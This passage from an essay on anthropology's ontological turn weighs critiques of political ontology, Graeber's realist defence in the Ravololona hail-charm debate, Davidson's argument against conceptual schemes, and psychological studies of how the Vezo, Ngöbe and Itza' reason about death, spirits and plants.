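Bessire and Bond also complain that the turn distracts from poverty and pollution. They would rather start from "a shared world of unevenly distributed problems". David Bond studies the damage that oil and its products do. Winds and currents carry industrial chemicals to the Arctic, where they build up in the bodies of people who never used them, and waste from the Ok Tedi mine in Papua New Guinea has poisoned a river that people depend on. Anthropologists who concentrate on shamans' visions of nature have little to say about such harm.

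The second complaint does not fit these three cases well, since they are about a hacienda, a mine, ranches and a dam, and de la Cadena and Blaser say plainly who took or wanted the land. Bessire and Bond object to Blaser's work in particular, saying that he had to reconstruct a Yshiro ontology that not all Yshiro share. But Blaser reports this himself. He writes that the plan for the hunt came out of an argument among shamans, Christians and people who needed money, and that some Innu leaders dismissed the elders' concerns as romantic. Bessire and Bond acknowledge in a note that his approach leaves room for conflicting positions among Indigenous people.

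They seem right about the test, and the Labrador case supports them. Innu from Quebec, whom the province had left out of the talks about the dam, hunted animals from a protected herd to show that they too had a say in the territory. A reader of the CBC's news site wrote that the hunters' ancestors must be rolling in their graves, and many other Canadians of European descent took the hunt as proof that talk of a spiritual bond was a ruse. Public support that depends on Indigenous people behaving like conservationists disappears when they hunt in protest. The obvious remedy is to keep land rights independent of ontology. An Ayoreo man who has renounced the myths has as good a claim to the forest he lost as he had before. Political ontologists can agree with this, but studying earth-beings does not help him make that claim.

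### Who said it first

Zoe Todd, a Métis anthropologist from Canada, went to hear Latour speak in Edinburgh in February 2013. In an October 2014 blog post, *An Indigenous Feminist's take on the Ontological Turn: "ontology" is just another word for colonialism*, Todd recalls that Latour's remarks on the climate as a common political concern sounded a lot like what Inuit friends had taught Todd about it. Todd waited for Latour to credit Indigenous thinkers, but he never did. In the longer article that followed, Todd (2016) asks how anthropologists can acknowledge the Indigenous scholars whose work informs current academic fashions, and how universities can stop shutting them out.

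The political ontologists do somewhat better than Latour did that evening. De la Cadena quotes Justo Oxa, an Indigenous schoolteacher, on what an ayllu is, and in her acknowledgments she lists Nazario Turpo among her "silent coauthors", but she signed the article alone. Blaser's paper on the Yshiro cites the Indigenous scholars Gregory Cajete and Anne Waters only in a note, in a list of mostly anthropologists. So the complaint is largely fair. Although it does not show that anything in these papers is false, it gives readers a reason for caution. Anthropologists are outsiders too, and Prodechaco's press statement showed how an idea can change when outsiders restate it for their own purposes.

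In *Indigenous place-thought & agency amongst humans and non-humans* (2013), Vanessa Watts, who is Anishnaabe and Haudenosaunee, tells how Sky Woman fell through a hole in the sky, how birds slowed her fall, and how she and the turtle on whose back she landed began to form the earth. She concludes that the land is alive and thinks, and that people owe it their attention because their thoughts come from it. Watts complains that non-Indigenous writers use such accounts as a gateway for reimagining their own world. They take a principle or a moral from the story and leave out the claim that it happened. She insists that it did, and that it is not a myth or a legend.

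Watts's objection applies to most of the ontological turn. Holbraad declines to say whether what people tell him is true, and Descola treats every ontology as a variant of the others. The pluriverse seems closer to Watts's position because it grants that Sky Woman is real, but it confines her fall to the Haudenosaunee world. Watts says that Sky Woman fell and that the land where Watts and her readers live was the result.

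## The case that there is only one world

Someone who thinks that Sky Woman never fell disagrees with Watts about the history of one land. If Sky Woman fell only in the Haudenosaunee world, they have nothing to argue about. Realists, who hold that there is one world, which exists whatever anyone says about it, want such arguments to remain possible. David Graeber, an American anthropologist and anarchist, was a realist. His *Radical alterity is just another way of saying “reality”* (2015) defends a sentence he had once written about a charm against hail.

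### A charm called Ravololona

Graeber did his fieldwork between 1989 and 1991 in Betafo, in the highlands of Madagascar. People there use charms called *ody*, which are made of pieces of wood and other ingredients and get their power from unseen spirits. Ravololona is a famous one that keeps hail off the crops. In the nineteenth century a charm of that name was among the official protectors of the Merina kingdom, which got rid of these protectors when its queen became a Christian in 1869. When Graeber was there, a keeper had a version of Ravololona on the far side of a mountain from Betafo. People told him that the owner of a rival charm, Ravatomaina, had chased it there, and that the two charms still tried to push the hail onto each other's fields.

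In 2005 Graeber published an essay about charms like these and the African objects that European traders called fetishes. Owners said these objects were gods, but made them and threw them away as needed. Graeber thought people often show this double attitude when creating something together, such as a political authority, which has power only if enough people think it does. Near the end of the essay he remarked that "Ravololona cannot really prevent hail from falling on anyone's crops".

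In a lecture at Cambridge in May 2014, Viveiros de Castro cited this passage as an example of a move that anthropologists should no longer make. He compared it with the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's 1937 statement that witches, as the Azande of central Africa conceive them, cannot exist. Following the Brazilian anthropologist Marcio Goldman, he complained that Graeber had tried, without the Merina's knowledge, to save them from looking foolish with a theory of power they might well reject. The effort strengthened Graeber's own Marxist idea of what exists.

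In the published lecture, *Who is afraid of the ontological wolf?*, Viveiros de Castro (2015) also gives a more general reason. He says that conflicts about what exists have no "exterior and superior arbiter", a condition he calls ontological anarchy. An anthropologist who declares what a charm can really do is acting as that arbiter. Viveiros de Castro noted that not all political anarchists accept this kind of anarchy, and Graeber recognized that the remark was about him.

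### Whose ontology?

Graeber's first answer was that nobody he met in Madagascar called themselves Merina. They named their status group or the part of the country they came from, and when they talked about medicine they called themselves Malagasy. The word for medicine, *fanafody*, covers everything from a remedy for a sore throat to a charm that ties an opponent's tongue in a lawsuit. Ideas about medicine were much the same all over the island, while ideas about ancestors varied a good deal from place to place.

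If peoples with different ideas live in different worlds, then a farmer in Betafo and a fisherman in Tulear, a port far to the south-west, share a world when they take medicine but not when they honour their ancestors. Graeber asks why they could not then also share a world with New Yorkers when the subject is how diseases spread.

A pluralist, meaning someone who thinks there are many worlds, could accept this. Political ontologists already say that worlds overlap. But if people enter and leave a common world as the conversation moves from germs to grandparents, "sharing a world" seems to mean little more than agreeing about a subject.

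Anthropologists also have to decide who speaks for a people. Graeber's example is the Nuer of South Sudan. To report what exists for the Nuer, an anthropologist has to decide who counts as Nuer and whose word counts among them, and elders, prophets and priests may disagree. Nuer ideas about authority can't settle this, because the anthropologist has to decide whom to ask before learning what those ideas are. So a theory meant to stop outsiders from ruling on what exists still relies on an outsider to choose the local authorities.

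The "Merina world" was never isolated, either. In the seventeenth century, Malagasy medicine often included scraps of Arabic writing, and later it included trade beads and ornaments made from melted-down foreign silver. People constantly compared Malagasy and foreign ways of doing things, from eating breakfast to curing the sick.

### What people in Betafo said about the hail

Viveiros de Castro doubted that the Merina would accept Graeber's account. Graeber replied that people in Betafo said such things all the time. Many insisted that Ravololona could never stop hail and was a fraud, and they said the same of Ravatomaina, which belonged to an old and controversial local astrologer named Ratsizafy. Most were careful to add that other hail charms did work, or probably did, but a few thought that none did. People enjoyed these arguments so much that Graeber calls them a form of entertainment,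 and he says he was joining in when he wrote his sentence.

The doubts went beyond particular charms. Almost everyone agreed, when asked in general, that medicine could not harm a person who did not believe in it, and some said it could not harm anyone who did not know about it. But when they fell ill they went to a curer, who often told them that someone had secretly used medicine against them. A teenager named Narcisse, whose family had moved to the country from the city, told Graeber that the neighbours' medicine had no effect on him because he did not believe in that nonsense. His sister said she had thought she didn't believe in it either, but she supposed she must, since she kept getting sick.

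This refutes the charge that Graeber was overruling a view that all Malagasy held, but it is weaker evidence that his informants agreed with him. Someone who says that Ravololona is a fraud but that a better charm would work is like a patient who calls one doctor a quack but still trusts medicine. His doubts are consistent with a world where charms can move hail. The doubters of Ifá in Havana may be in a similar position. Only the few people who rejected all hail charms made the same claim as Graeber.

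Graeber anticipates the objection that even the sceptics are arguing about a kind of power that has no place in his own idea of the world, and that this may be the hidden Malagasy ontology. He replies that the phrase he heard most often when people spoke about spirits was "I don't know". Famous astrologers told him that nothing could be said about the spirits in their charms, not even whether a charm had one spirit or several, and that anyone who claimed otherwise was a liar or a fool. An anthropologist who works out a consistent theory of these spirits and calls it Malagasy reality therefore attributes to Malagasy people a certainty they say nobody can have.

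The realist can argue more simply from the rivalry between the two charms. If Ravatomaina pushes the hail over the mountain, it falls on someone else's crops. The owners of both charms, their customers and the sceptics are all talking about the same storm and where it went.

### No arbiter and no fact

Graeber thinks reality is whatever always exceeds our descriptions of it. He agrees with the anthropologists of the turn that another people's world can never be fully understood, but he would say the same of his neighbours and the weather, and he would add that the Malagasy astrologer doesn't fully understand his own charm either. His realism therefore allows for many theories of a single reality. None of them can capture all of it, and they may not translate neatly into one another.

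Graeber takes the philosophy behind this from Roy Bhaskar, the British founder of a school called critical realism. Bhaskar thought that philosophers since Descartes had kept confusing two questions, whether there is a world and whether we can have certain or complete knowledge of it. He called this the epistemic fallacy. According to Graeber, people who expect science to give a complete account of reality and people who deny any independent reality both commit it, because both assume that if a real world existed, we could in principle know all about it. The first group thinks we can, while the second thinks we can't and concludes that there is no such world.

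Bhaskar also had a positive argument, which starts from experiments. Scientists can reproduce a result reliably, but only if they work hard to exclude other influences. He asked what the world must be like for this to be both possible and necessary, and answered that many mechanisms are always at work, whether or not anyone is studying them, and that outside the laboratory they interfere with one another in ways nobody can fully predict. Some of them would continue unchanged if humans disappeared. A theory may shape what scientists look for and how they describe it without shaping those mechanisms.

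It is a fallacy to infer that there is no single fact because there is no arbiter. Two neighbours may dispute where a boundary stone stood fifty years ago. With no map and no living witness, nobody can settle the dispute, but the stone still stood in one place. Similarly, if no neutral judge can decide between a charm's owner and a meteorologist, it does not follow that the charm both did and did not turn the storm.

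Viveiros de Castro may not take this step. He writes that he is not claiming that there is one ontology or many, only that questions about what exists are political because they arise where people's practices collide. A realist can agree with that. If there is no arbiter, Graeber was not one either, and a foreigner who says that a charm does not work is just another participant in the argument. The objection makes more sense as a warning about power, because a professor's opinion of Ravololona can reach a government or an aid agency and Ratsizafy's probably cannot.

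Graeber's own complaint about power is that the turn shields Western science from challenge. Holbraad presented this protection as an advantage. Under the turn, a Cuban diviner may say that powder is power and no anthropologist will contradict him, but he can't tell a physicist anything about powder. A Buddhist reformer or a Maoist revolutionary with a message for all humanity would have to confine it to her own people.

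A realist can disagree with such a person and can also find out that she was right. Graeber asks what would follow if Ravololona could stop the hail. He thinks this is unlikely, but he points out that only someone who allows that some magic fails can claim that other magic works. Evans-Pritchard once saw a bright light while walking in his garden after midnight. It moved behind the huts towards a homestead where an old resident died the next morning. Azande told him he had seen witchcraft, and he never discovered what the light was.

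Graeber's most damaging objection to the claim of many worlds is that it makes the ontological turn an extreme form of idealism, the view that ideas make reality. Nobody in the movement says that water runs uphill somewhere, or that tapirs would live in villages if no Amazonian had ever said so. Each "nature" therefore exists only in relation to a group of people who share certain ideas. The turn's proponents would reply that they reject the division between ideas and matter on which the label "idealism" depends. But they would then need to explain what sustains a world without falling back on what people think and say.

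### What the Manchester audience voted on

In 2008, an audience in Manchester voted about two to one against the motion "Ontology is just another word for culture". Judging by the speeches, published under the same title (Carrithers, Candea and colleagues 2010), the audience was hardly voting for many worlds.

Holbraad, who opposed the motion, used the Nuer statement that twins are birds, from Evans-Pritchard's work. He argued that recording the statement as a belief makes the Nuer wrong, when the anthropologist may have misunderstood them. The Nuer may be speaking of something for which she has no concept, and so be "talking past us rather than against us".

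His partner, Karen Sykes, based her case on the *malanggan* of New Ireland, carved figures that people show briefly at a funeral feast and then burn. She interpreted the carving as an answer to the question of what kind of thing a life is. She argued that culture consists of people's answers to ontological questions, so "culture" and "ontology" cannot mean the same thing. But she also said that comparing these answers lets anthropologists ask new questions about "shared experience in a common world". So one of the two winning speakers assumed that there is a common world, the view Graeber wanted to defend.

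Michael Carrithers showed a photograph of a small boy in Sri Lanka whose mother had just put him on his knees in front of a Buddhist monk. The boy was learning a posture. A learned monk might explain it with a word that means "high-and-lowness", and an anthropologist might speak of an ontology of hierarchy, but the boy could kneel gracefully all his life without having either idea. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a people's ontology from its practices, because people can make the same bow with different ideas about what monks are, or with none.

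Matei Candea argued for the motion although he sympathised with the turn. He compared "culture" to a currency devalued by inflation, and "ontology" to a return to the gold standard. But the new word has the same problems as the old one, such as who belongs to a people and whether anyone can belong to two. Candea said an anthropologist could in principle find different ontologies in two Jain ritual specialists who disagree about a ceremony, but in practice anthropologists kept finding them where they had once found cultures, among Amerindians or Melanesians.

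Holbraad answered that an ontology, unlike a culture, does not belong to anyone, because the anthropologist constructs it, and that a difficult poem might require one as much as the Nuer do. He also said he would have voted for the motion if it had not contained the word "just". Candea proposed deleting the word, but too few people supported him. Soumhya Venkatesan, who edited the transcript, thought the result might have been very different without it.

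During the discussion, Holbraad granted that 98% of the time the Nuer treat birds as birds and twins pretty much as humans. He meant this as a small concession, but the most famous argument against separate worlds of thought depends on the point he conceded.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson published that argument in 1974, in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme". A conceptual scheme is a way of sorting experience or the world. Many thinkers had suggested that different peoples or periods have different schemes, so that what is real in one may not be real in another. Davidson mentioned the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics foreign to English, and the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who said that scientists before and after a revolution work in different worlds. He pointed out that both men explained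 these foreign schemes in ordinary English.

His argument runs roughly like this.

1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, so two schemes differ only if speakers of one language cannot translate the other into their own.
2. We have no reason to think that a people's sounds and gestures are a language at all, with true and false sentences, unless we can translate a good deal of it.
3. We can translate a language only if we assume that its speakers are right, by our standards, about most ordinary things.
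4. So any scheme that we could recognise as a scheme is one we can largely translate, and its owners mostly agree with us.

For the second step, Davidson asks what someone could mean by a scheme that is largely true but that nobody can translate. He turns to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who required an account of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of this form:

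*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the person giving the account. For example, "*La neige est blanche*" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, we have nothing to put in place of *p*. Davidson thinks we then have no idea what it would mean for the sentence to be true, so the phrase "true but untranslatable" is empty.

The third step concerns the Nuer. Davidson imagines two friends watching a ketch sail past. Ketches and yawls are both sailing boats with two masts, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. One friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have a false belief about the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" to mean what his friend calls a ketch. The remark alone doesn't show which. His friend can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, such as that there is a boat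 and that it is on the water. Davidson calls this the principle of charity, and he thinks interpreters have to follow it.

Holbraad's two readings of "twins are birds" correspond to the two readings of "yawl". Choosing between them requires knowing that the Nuer word means "bird", and Evans-Pritchard could know this only because the Nuer used it for ordinary birds nearly all the time. If he had misunderstood everything the Nuer said, he could not have reported that they said anything about twins.

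Davidson's argument works well against the idea of a world of thought that is wholly closed to outsiders. An anthropologist could have no evidence that a people lives in such a world, and describing it in detail would show that it is not closed. Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of several conceptual schemes, we can't make sense of a single scheme shared by all humans either, and that we should stop picturing a scheme on one side and an uninterpreted world on the other.

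### When only some of it translates

Hardly anyone in the ontological turn claims that other worlds are completely closed, so partial failures of translation are important to the debate. The German philosopher Hans-Johann Glock thinks that Davidson's argument fails in these cases. In his view, peoples can have different concepts even when they can translate each other's sentences, and they can fail to translate what others say without doubting that it is language. If he is right, the first premise is false and the second is too strong. We need to understand much of what people say, but we can learn to understand a word we cannot translate.

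Graeber gives an example from Madagascar. *Hasina* is any power that works in a way nobody can understand. Ancestors, medicine and persuasive speech all have it, and the word is also used for the gifts that people offer to unknown forces. Graeber was puzzled that people said *hasina* where an English speaker would say "luck". Then he noticed that his friends, including those who spoke European languages, were just as puzzled when he asked them the chance of the van leaving in the next ten minutes. He came to think that using numbers to describe what one doesn't know was as peculiar as *hasina*.

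No English word translates *hasina*, but Graeber learned to use it, and a reader can get a fair idea of it from a paragraph. He could not have learned the word if he and his friends had not agreed about vans, departures and lost bags. So the case supports Glock's view of concepts and Davidson's view that common ground is necessary.

Davidson's answer to partial failures of translation was that there is no clear line between having different concepts and having different opinions, because we can separate what people mean from what they believe only by assuming that we agree with them about other things. A Malagasy traveller who finds Graeber's odds absurd might lack the idea of numerical chance, or might have it and think it doesn't apply to vans. These cases are sometimes, but not always, hard to tell apart. Someone who disputes that the odds are ten to one will name other odds or offer a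 bet, while someone without the idea will ask what the number measures.

Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with differences in concepts and with the claim that peoples sort beings differently. These differences do little to support the strong claim that peoples live in different worlds, because a traveller who thinks in terms of *hasina* and one who thinks in terms of odds are waiting for the same van.

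### Giving up the scheme

The philosophers Martin Paleček and Mark Risjord defend the turn against Davidson's argument by claiming that his work supports it. Davidson was arguing against people who think that a culture is a system of beliefs that represents a single world from one point of view. Anthropologists like Viveiros de Castro and Holbraad no longer think of cultures this way. They do not say that Cubans or Amazonians see the world through a scheme, so an argument about schemes does not apply to them. Paleček and Risjord think that the turn even develops the position of Davidson's later essays, in which he rejects the idea that thoughts are inner pictures of outer things.

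They seem right that the turn and Davidson oppose the same idea. The old formula of one nature and many cultures treats nature as an uninterpreted world and cultures as schemes for interpreting it, so it is hard to defend if nobody compares schemes with an uninterpreted world. A realist who relies on Davidson has to give up the formula too. He can still disagree with the Nuer about twins and say they are mistaken, but he can't claim that he has seen nature without concepts while they see it through theirs.

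The later Davidson replaces schemes with an idea that is less welcome to a pluralist. He describes a triangle in which two people respond to each other and to the same object, and their words get meaning from this. Suppose an anthropologist and her host both turn when a peccary crosses the path, and he says a word. She learns what the word means by connecting it with what they both noticed. The third corner of the triangle is something they share, like the gourd that the lost man took from the jaguars. So an anthropologist can follow Davidson in refusing to treat other people's statements as pictures of nature, but his account doesn't support the idea that she and her host met different animals.

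### "Ontology" as a tool

Turska and Ludwig (2023), in *Back by popular demand, ontology*, look for a position between Graeber and the movement he attacks. Graeber had complained that anthropologists use the word "ontology" in a sense that has little to do with the philosophers' one. In their summary of his complaint, philosophers mean an inquiry into what exists, while anthropologists mean one possible result of such an inquiry. Turska and Ludwig accept that the two senses differ but think Graeber has missed why anthropologists use the word as they do.

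Turska and Ludwig begin by separating two groups that critics tend to lump together. Some authors, such as Ingold, make a first-order claim about the world. They reject the division between nature and culture because they think the world is not divided that way. Others, such as Descola and Viveiros de Castro, make second-order claims about the frameworks in which people say what the world is like, often without committing themselves to any of those frameworks. Turska and Ludwig argue that for the second group, "ontology" is a heuristic, a tool that directs attention to something without defining it exactly. Researchers use it to attend to how a community interprets things, treating those interpretations as a source of knowledge and leaving the community in charge of them.

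This helps explain why anthropologists want the word even if there is only one world. One reason is accuracy, which was Holbraad's concern with the Nuer, and another is fairness. Indigenous communities often know a great deal about the plants and animals around them, but scientists may dismiss what they say as naive because they express it in terms of spirits. Once officials regard a community's knowledge as mere belief, the community also loses influence over decisions about its land and water. A realist can share these concerns. She can trust a hunter's report about where the caribou have gone even if she doubts his account of who sent them.

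Turska and Ludwig admit that, from a philosopher's point of view, the case for calling such claims "knowledge" may give too little attention to whether they are justified. In its defence, they point out that sociologists of knowledge often explain true and false beliefs in the same way and leave it to others to say which are true. That rule is sensible for an observer, but it doesn't help the farmer who has to decide whether to pay for a charm and who most needs to know if it works.

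They also report the movement's view that outsiders should not question whether a community's framework is valid. In Betafo, many neighbours of the astrologer Ratsizafy said his charm was a fraud. If Graeber had kept quiet out of respect for the local ontology, he would in effect have taken Ratsizafy's side.

### What each side would have to show

Anthropologists who use "ontology" only as a tool have little to disagree about with realists. A pluralist, who makes the strong claim that there is more than one world, needs a case that realists cannot explain. Realists can explain a strange statement by saying that the speaker is mistaken or means something else by the words. The pluralist would therefore have to find a statement that contradicts what others say about the same event, with no difference in meaning, and show that we understand the people involved better if we take both sides to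 be right. She would also have to say where one world ends and the next begins without relying on the old divisions between peoples and cultures.

The realist would have to describe the disputed event in terms that both parties accept, and then find a test that both think fair before they know the result. This is easier for hail than for many other things. The owner of a hail charm and a sceptic could agree to compare damaged fields over twenty summers. But the owner might object that a charm resents being tested; people in Madagascar also told Graeber that some powers punish those who scoff at them. It is harder to find a test for whether a dead grandmother is at peace, or a neutral description of what is at stake.

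Something like the first kind of test did take place. Radama I, who ruled the Merina kingdom in the early nineteenth century, told foreign visitors that its official charms were frauds and that religion was a political institution. He used to hide an object in his palace and challenge the charms' keepers to find it. Observers at the time wrote that the keepers always failed, but in stories Malagasy people told later, some of which Graeber heard himself, the most powerful charms miraculously succeeded. A realist thinks one of these accounts is wrong about what happened in the palace, and would want to know how early the stories of success began. A pluralist who says both accounts are right has to explain where the hidden object was when the search ended.

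## Do people reason as the anthropologists say? The psychological evidence

Psychologists can test what people take to exist, although they can't find out where Radama's hidden object was. Descola left this testing to them when he suggested that his four types might be habits of mind. Anthropologists rely heavily on what people tell them about spirits or ancestors, but people may reason differently when nobody has raised the subject.

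Rita Astuti, an anthropologist at the London School of Economics, studied the Vezo, a fishing people on the west coast of Madagascar. She found that Vezo adults' explanations of why children resemble their parents did not match their predictions about new cases. In *What happens after death*, she gives this mismatch as a reason for asking people to judge invented cases instead of asking what they believe.

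### The corpse and the tomb

Astuti and Harris (2008), in *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, used this method to find out what the Vezo think survives death. Astuti interviewed 56 children aged 8 to 17 and 46 adults, all from one village of about a thousand people. Half heard a story about Rampy, a man who falls ill and dies. The other half heard about Rapeto, an elder with many descendants, whose family builds him a tomb. Astuti then asked 14 questions about the dead man, seven about his body, such as whether his heart beats, and seven about his mind, such as whether he knows his wife's name.

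On average, people who had heard the corpse story said that 12.1 of the 14 processes had stopped, while those who had heard the tomb story said 9.9. After the corpse story, 46% of the children and 35% of the adults said that everything stops, compared with 4% and 17% after the tomb story.

Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo have two ideas of death, which come to mind in different circumstances. On this account, researchers should ask when Vezo people believe in the ancestors rather than whether they do. When a woman dies, her relatives will wash the corpse in cold water and yank the tangles out of its hair because it feels nothing. Before they nail down the coffin, they show her to her children and order them never to call her name again, as though she might come back.

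These two practices conflict less than they seem to. Most Vezo adults say that the *fanahy*, roughly the spirit, leaves the body permanently at death, so pulling the hair hurts nobody and the dead woman may still return. People may also have taken "he" in the questions to mean a body after one story and an ancestor after the other. Viveiros de Castro would call that an equivocation, and a single ontology could cover both answers. Astuti partly guarded against this by also asking about the body, the mind and the spirit by name. The story still affected the answers slightly. After the corpse story, people said on average that 2.3 of the three had stopped, compared with 2.0 after the tomb story.

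The only answers that don't fit with ancestors at all came from people who said that everything stops. Among adults, the percentages work out to eight of 23 after the corpse story and four of 23 after the tomb story. Astuti reports in *Ancestors and the afterlife* that not every Vezo thinks the spirit survives, so some of the eight may have been doubters, like Graeber's neighbours in Betafo. Nobody heard both stories, so the results don't show any individual contradicting themselves. The difference among the children, 13 of 28 against one of 28, is much harder to attribute to chance.

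A second study, with 34 younger children, suggests how the two ideas develop. Five-year-olds answered at random. Seven-year-olds said that nearly all functions, both bodily and mental, stop at death, for a man as for a bird. Adults were more likely than older children to say that the dead know and remember things. So the Vezo seem to learn first that death ends everything and later that the ancestors are watching, without giving up the first idea. This gives little support to Descola's appeal to developmental psychology, because even if infants can tell minds from bodies, these seven-year-olds did not apply the distinction to the dead. But they had not heard about a tomb, and hearing about one might have changed their answers.

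The pattern also appears outside Madagascar. Harris and a colleague had earlier told children in Madrid a story about a grandparent's death, featuring either a doctor or a priest. The children were more likely to say that something survives when the story featured a priest, and the eleven-year-olds showed this double view more clearly than the seven-year-olds.

### Witches and viruses

*The Coexistence of Natural and Supernatural Explanations Across Cultures and Development* (Legare, Evans and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on how people explain illness, death and the origin of species. It concludes that the same individuals use both natural and supernatural explanations for the same events. According to Life & Letters (2012), a University of Texas magazine, the review covered more than 30 studies of people aged 5 to 75. The researchers also drew on interviews with 366 people in South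 Africa, where both clinics and traditional healers are available.

Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman published the South African results in 2008. Most people gave biological causes for illness, but many also blamed witchcraft, and adults did so more than children. Some combined the two, saying that a witch could put a person infected with HIV in someone's path.

Someone who believes in both witches and viruses does not need two ontologies, because one world can contain both. Evans-Pritchard's Azande knew that termites make granaries collapse, and used witchcraft to explain why one fell when particular people were sitting under it. Center for Humans and Nature's *How People Use Science and the Supernatural to Explain Traumatic Events* similarly finds that science often explains how something happened and the supernatural explains why. The review shows that people rarely choose between the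 two kinds of explanation, but they can hold both within one ontology. It is therefore weaker evidence that people move between ontologies than the Vezo children's answers are.

It does affect what people want. A patient who thinks a witch sent the infected man will welcome the clinic's drugs but will also want something done about the witch.

### Some stones and a dead bear

Anthropologists noticed this kind of flexibility long before psychologists measured it. In the 1930s the American anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell worked with Ojibwe people along the Berens River in Canada. Ojibwe grammar puts the word for stone in the same class as words for people and animals, so Hallowell asked an old man whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long time and answered, "No! But some are."

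Hallowell also heard about a trader who dug up a large stone in his potato patch and told the leader of a local ceremony that it must belong in his lodge. The leader bent down, quietly asked the stone whether it had ever been there, and reported that it had not.

Anyone who listed stones among the living beings of "the Ojibwe ontology" would therefore be wrong about most stones. The old man seems to have kept an open mind about stones in general and judged particular ones by experience. But the ceremonial leader thought a stone might answer him, while it would not have occurred to the trader to ask it anything. One conversation cannot show how many Ojibwe people thought this way, but it does show that even a fluent speaker could not tell from the grammar of his own language whether a stone was alive.

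The Danish anthropologist Rane Willerslev reports that the Yukaghir, hunters in north-eastern Siberia, try to keep a dead bear's spirit from learning who killed it. He was with two hunters who had shot a bear, and the older one was cutting out its eyes while croaking like a raven, so that the bear would blame a bird. The younger man then shouted to the bear that a man had killed it, and told it the older hunter's name. The older hunter froze, and then both men burst out laughing. Willerslev thinks that anthropologists may take animism more seriously than animists do.

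The joke does not show that the hunters disbelieved in the spirit, since people also laugh on occasions they take seriously, such as funerals. It was funny because it broke a rule that both men knew, and the older hunter, still laughing, told his companion to stop fooling around and build a platform for the bear's bones. But an anthropologist who wrote down only the croaking would have made the hunters sound more certain and more solemn than they were.

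### What a plant can do

Even if people switch explanations and joke about spirits, the differences between peoples seem to be more than things they say on certain occasions. Some of the best evidence for this comes from experiments with the Ngöbe, an Indigenous people of Panama who live by farming, fishing and diving. *Who's at Stake?* (ojalehto 2017) describes the experiments, which ojalehto carried out with the psychologist Douglas Medin and a Ngöbe researcher, Salino García.

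The researchers first asked 23 Ngöbe adults and 33 students at an American university whether a plant would change direction to reach something good for it, such as sunlight. Both groups mostly said yes, the Ngöbe 82% of the time and the students 91%. The researchers then asked whether plants can feel, want, think, see or feel pain. The Ngöbe said yes 61% of the time and the students 26%. The Ngöbe were more than seven times as likely as the students to say that plants feel pain.

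It is not clear how much of this is disagreement. ojalehto suggests that for many Ngöbe, a plant shows pain by producing sap when someone cuts it. The students could agree about the sap and still deny the pain, because they think pain requires a mind. The two groups do differ, but partly in what they mean by "pain".

A second experiment, with 17 of the Ngöbe and 30 of the students, avoided the problem by asking for predictions. The participants saw drawings of plants whose roots were connected. In one case, insects attacked a plant, and participants predicted whether its neighbour would be ready when the insects reached it. Across this case and a similar one about drought, 91% of the Ngöbe's predictions were that the neighbour would be prepared, compared with 70% of the students'. The Ngöbe were also more likely to predict that a plant would leave more water or light for its offspring or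 siblings (59% compared with 32%). Botanists have only recently found evidence that plants do such things, and still argue about what it means.

The explanations differed more than the predictions. Of 31 explanations that Ngöbe participants gave for the signalling, 20 described a social purpose, such as one tree warning another to save water. Only two of the students' 42 did. One student called the signalling "some sort of chain reaction thing". The two groups could predict the same event but disagree about what kind of event it was. A person can be grateful to a tree that gives a warning, or think it wrong to cut that tree down, in a way that makes little sense if the tree is only part of a chain reaction.

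Psychologists have usually said that people who credit plants with wants are applying ideas about minds too widely. ojalehto argues instead that the Ngöbe look for communication, which plants can take part in without having a mind. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (2017) extends the comparison to robots, computers and natural things such as the sun and the ocean, and finds systematic differences there too. In *Cognition Beyond the Human*, ojalehto mays, Seligman and Medin (2020) bring such experiments into the anthropological debate about animism. But communication is not always friendly. In *Forest Cosmo-Politics and the Agency of Plants*, Kujawska (2026) writes that the Asháninka of Peru value plants as allies in a forest where humans, animals and spirits manipulate and prey on one another.

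The comparison is weakened by the fact that the Ngöbe grow plants for a living and most of the students presumably do not. The researchers reply that botanists, who know far more than students, long missed the same behaviour. That is a fair point, but American students who grew up outside cities and towns predicted more communication between plants than the others, so experience probably explains part of the gap. American farmers would have made a better comparison. The Ngöbe also answered in interviews, while the students answered on a computer.

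The researchers then used a program to look for shared patterns in the answers from both experiments, leaving out the first experiment's predictions about movement. They did not include anyone's group in the data. The program found two patterns. In the first, plants have nearly all the capacities that animals have, and in the second they have few. Of the 30 students, 28 had the second pattern. The Ngöbe split nine to eight, so a researcher who knew only that someone was Ngöbe could predict their pattern little better than by chance. Ngöbe with the first pattern were more likely to belong to a Ngöbe church that teaches traditional practices, while the rest tended to be Evangelicals or to attend no church.

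*Do (We Think That) Plants Have Agency?* points out that most research on how people recognise agents has been about humans, so researchers have a lot of room to test this further.

### The trees that the spirits like

A project in Guatemala comes closer to linking what exists for people with how they treat it. In *The Cultural Mind*, Atran, Medin and Ross compared three groups who farmed the same rainforest by clearing and burning plots. The Itza' Maya had lived there for centuries. Spanish-speaking Ladinos and Q'eqchi' Maya from the highlands had arrived in recent decades. The Q'eqchi' cleared forest more than five times as fast as the Itza', and the Ladinos twice as fast.

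The researchers asked people in each group to rank 21 kinds of plant by their importance to several parties, including their own community, God and the forest spirits, whom the Itza' call *arux*. Itza' men largely agreed about which plants the arux favour. How many animals the Itza' thought a plant was connected with, and whether they said people helped or harmed it, together accounted for 63% of the variation in these rankings. What the Itza' said about helping and harming plants, together with which plants they considered weeds, accounted for 46% of the variation in how many trees of each kind the researchers counted on their land. The researchers found no comparable link between reports and tree counts in the other two groups.

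So the evidence linking the spirits' preferences to sparing trees is indirect, because the researchers do not report comparing those preferences with the tree counts. The influence could also run the other way. A man who has always protected the chicle tree may assume that the arux like it too. Atran and colleagues say they cannot tell whether any one part of Itza' belief is necessary for Itza' practice. A similar claim has been made about Indonesian Borneo. In December 2025, Mongabay's *Spirituality and conservation News* listed a report that a taboo on harming the spirits of strangler figs protects forests there.

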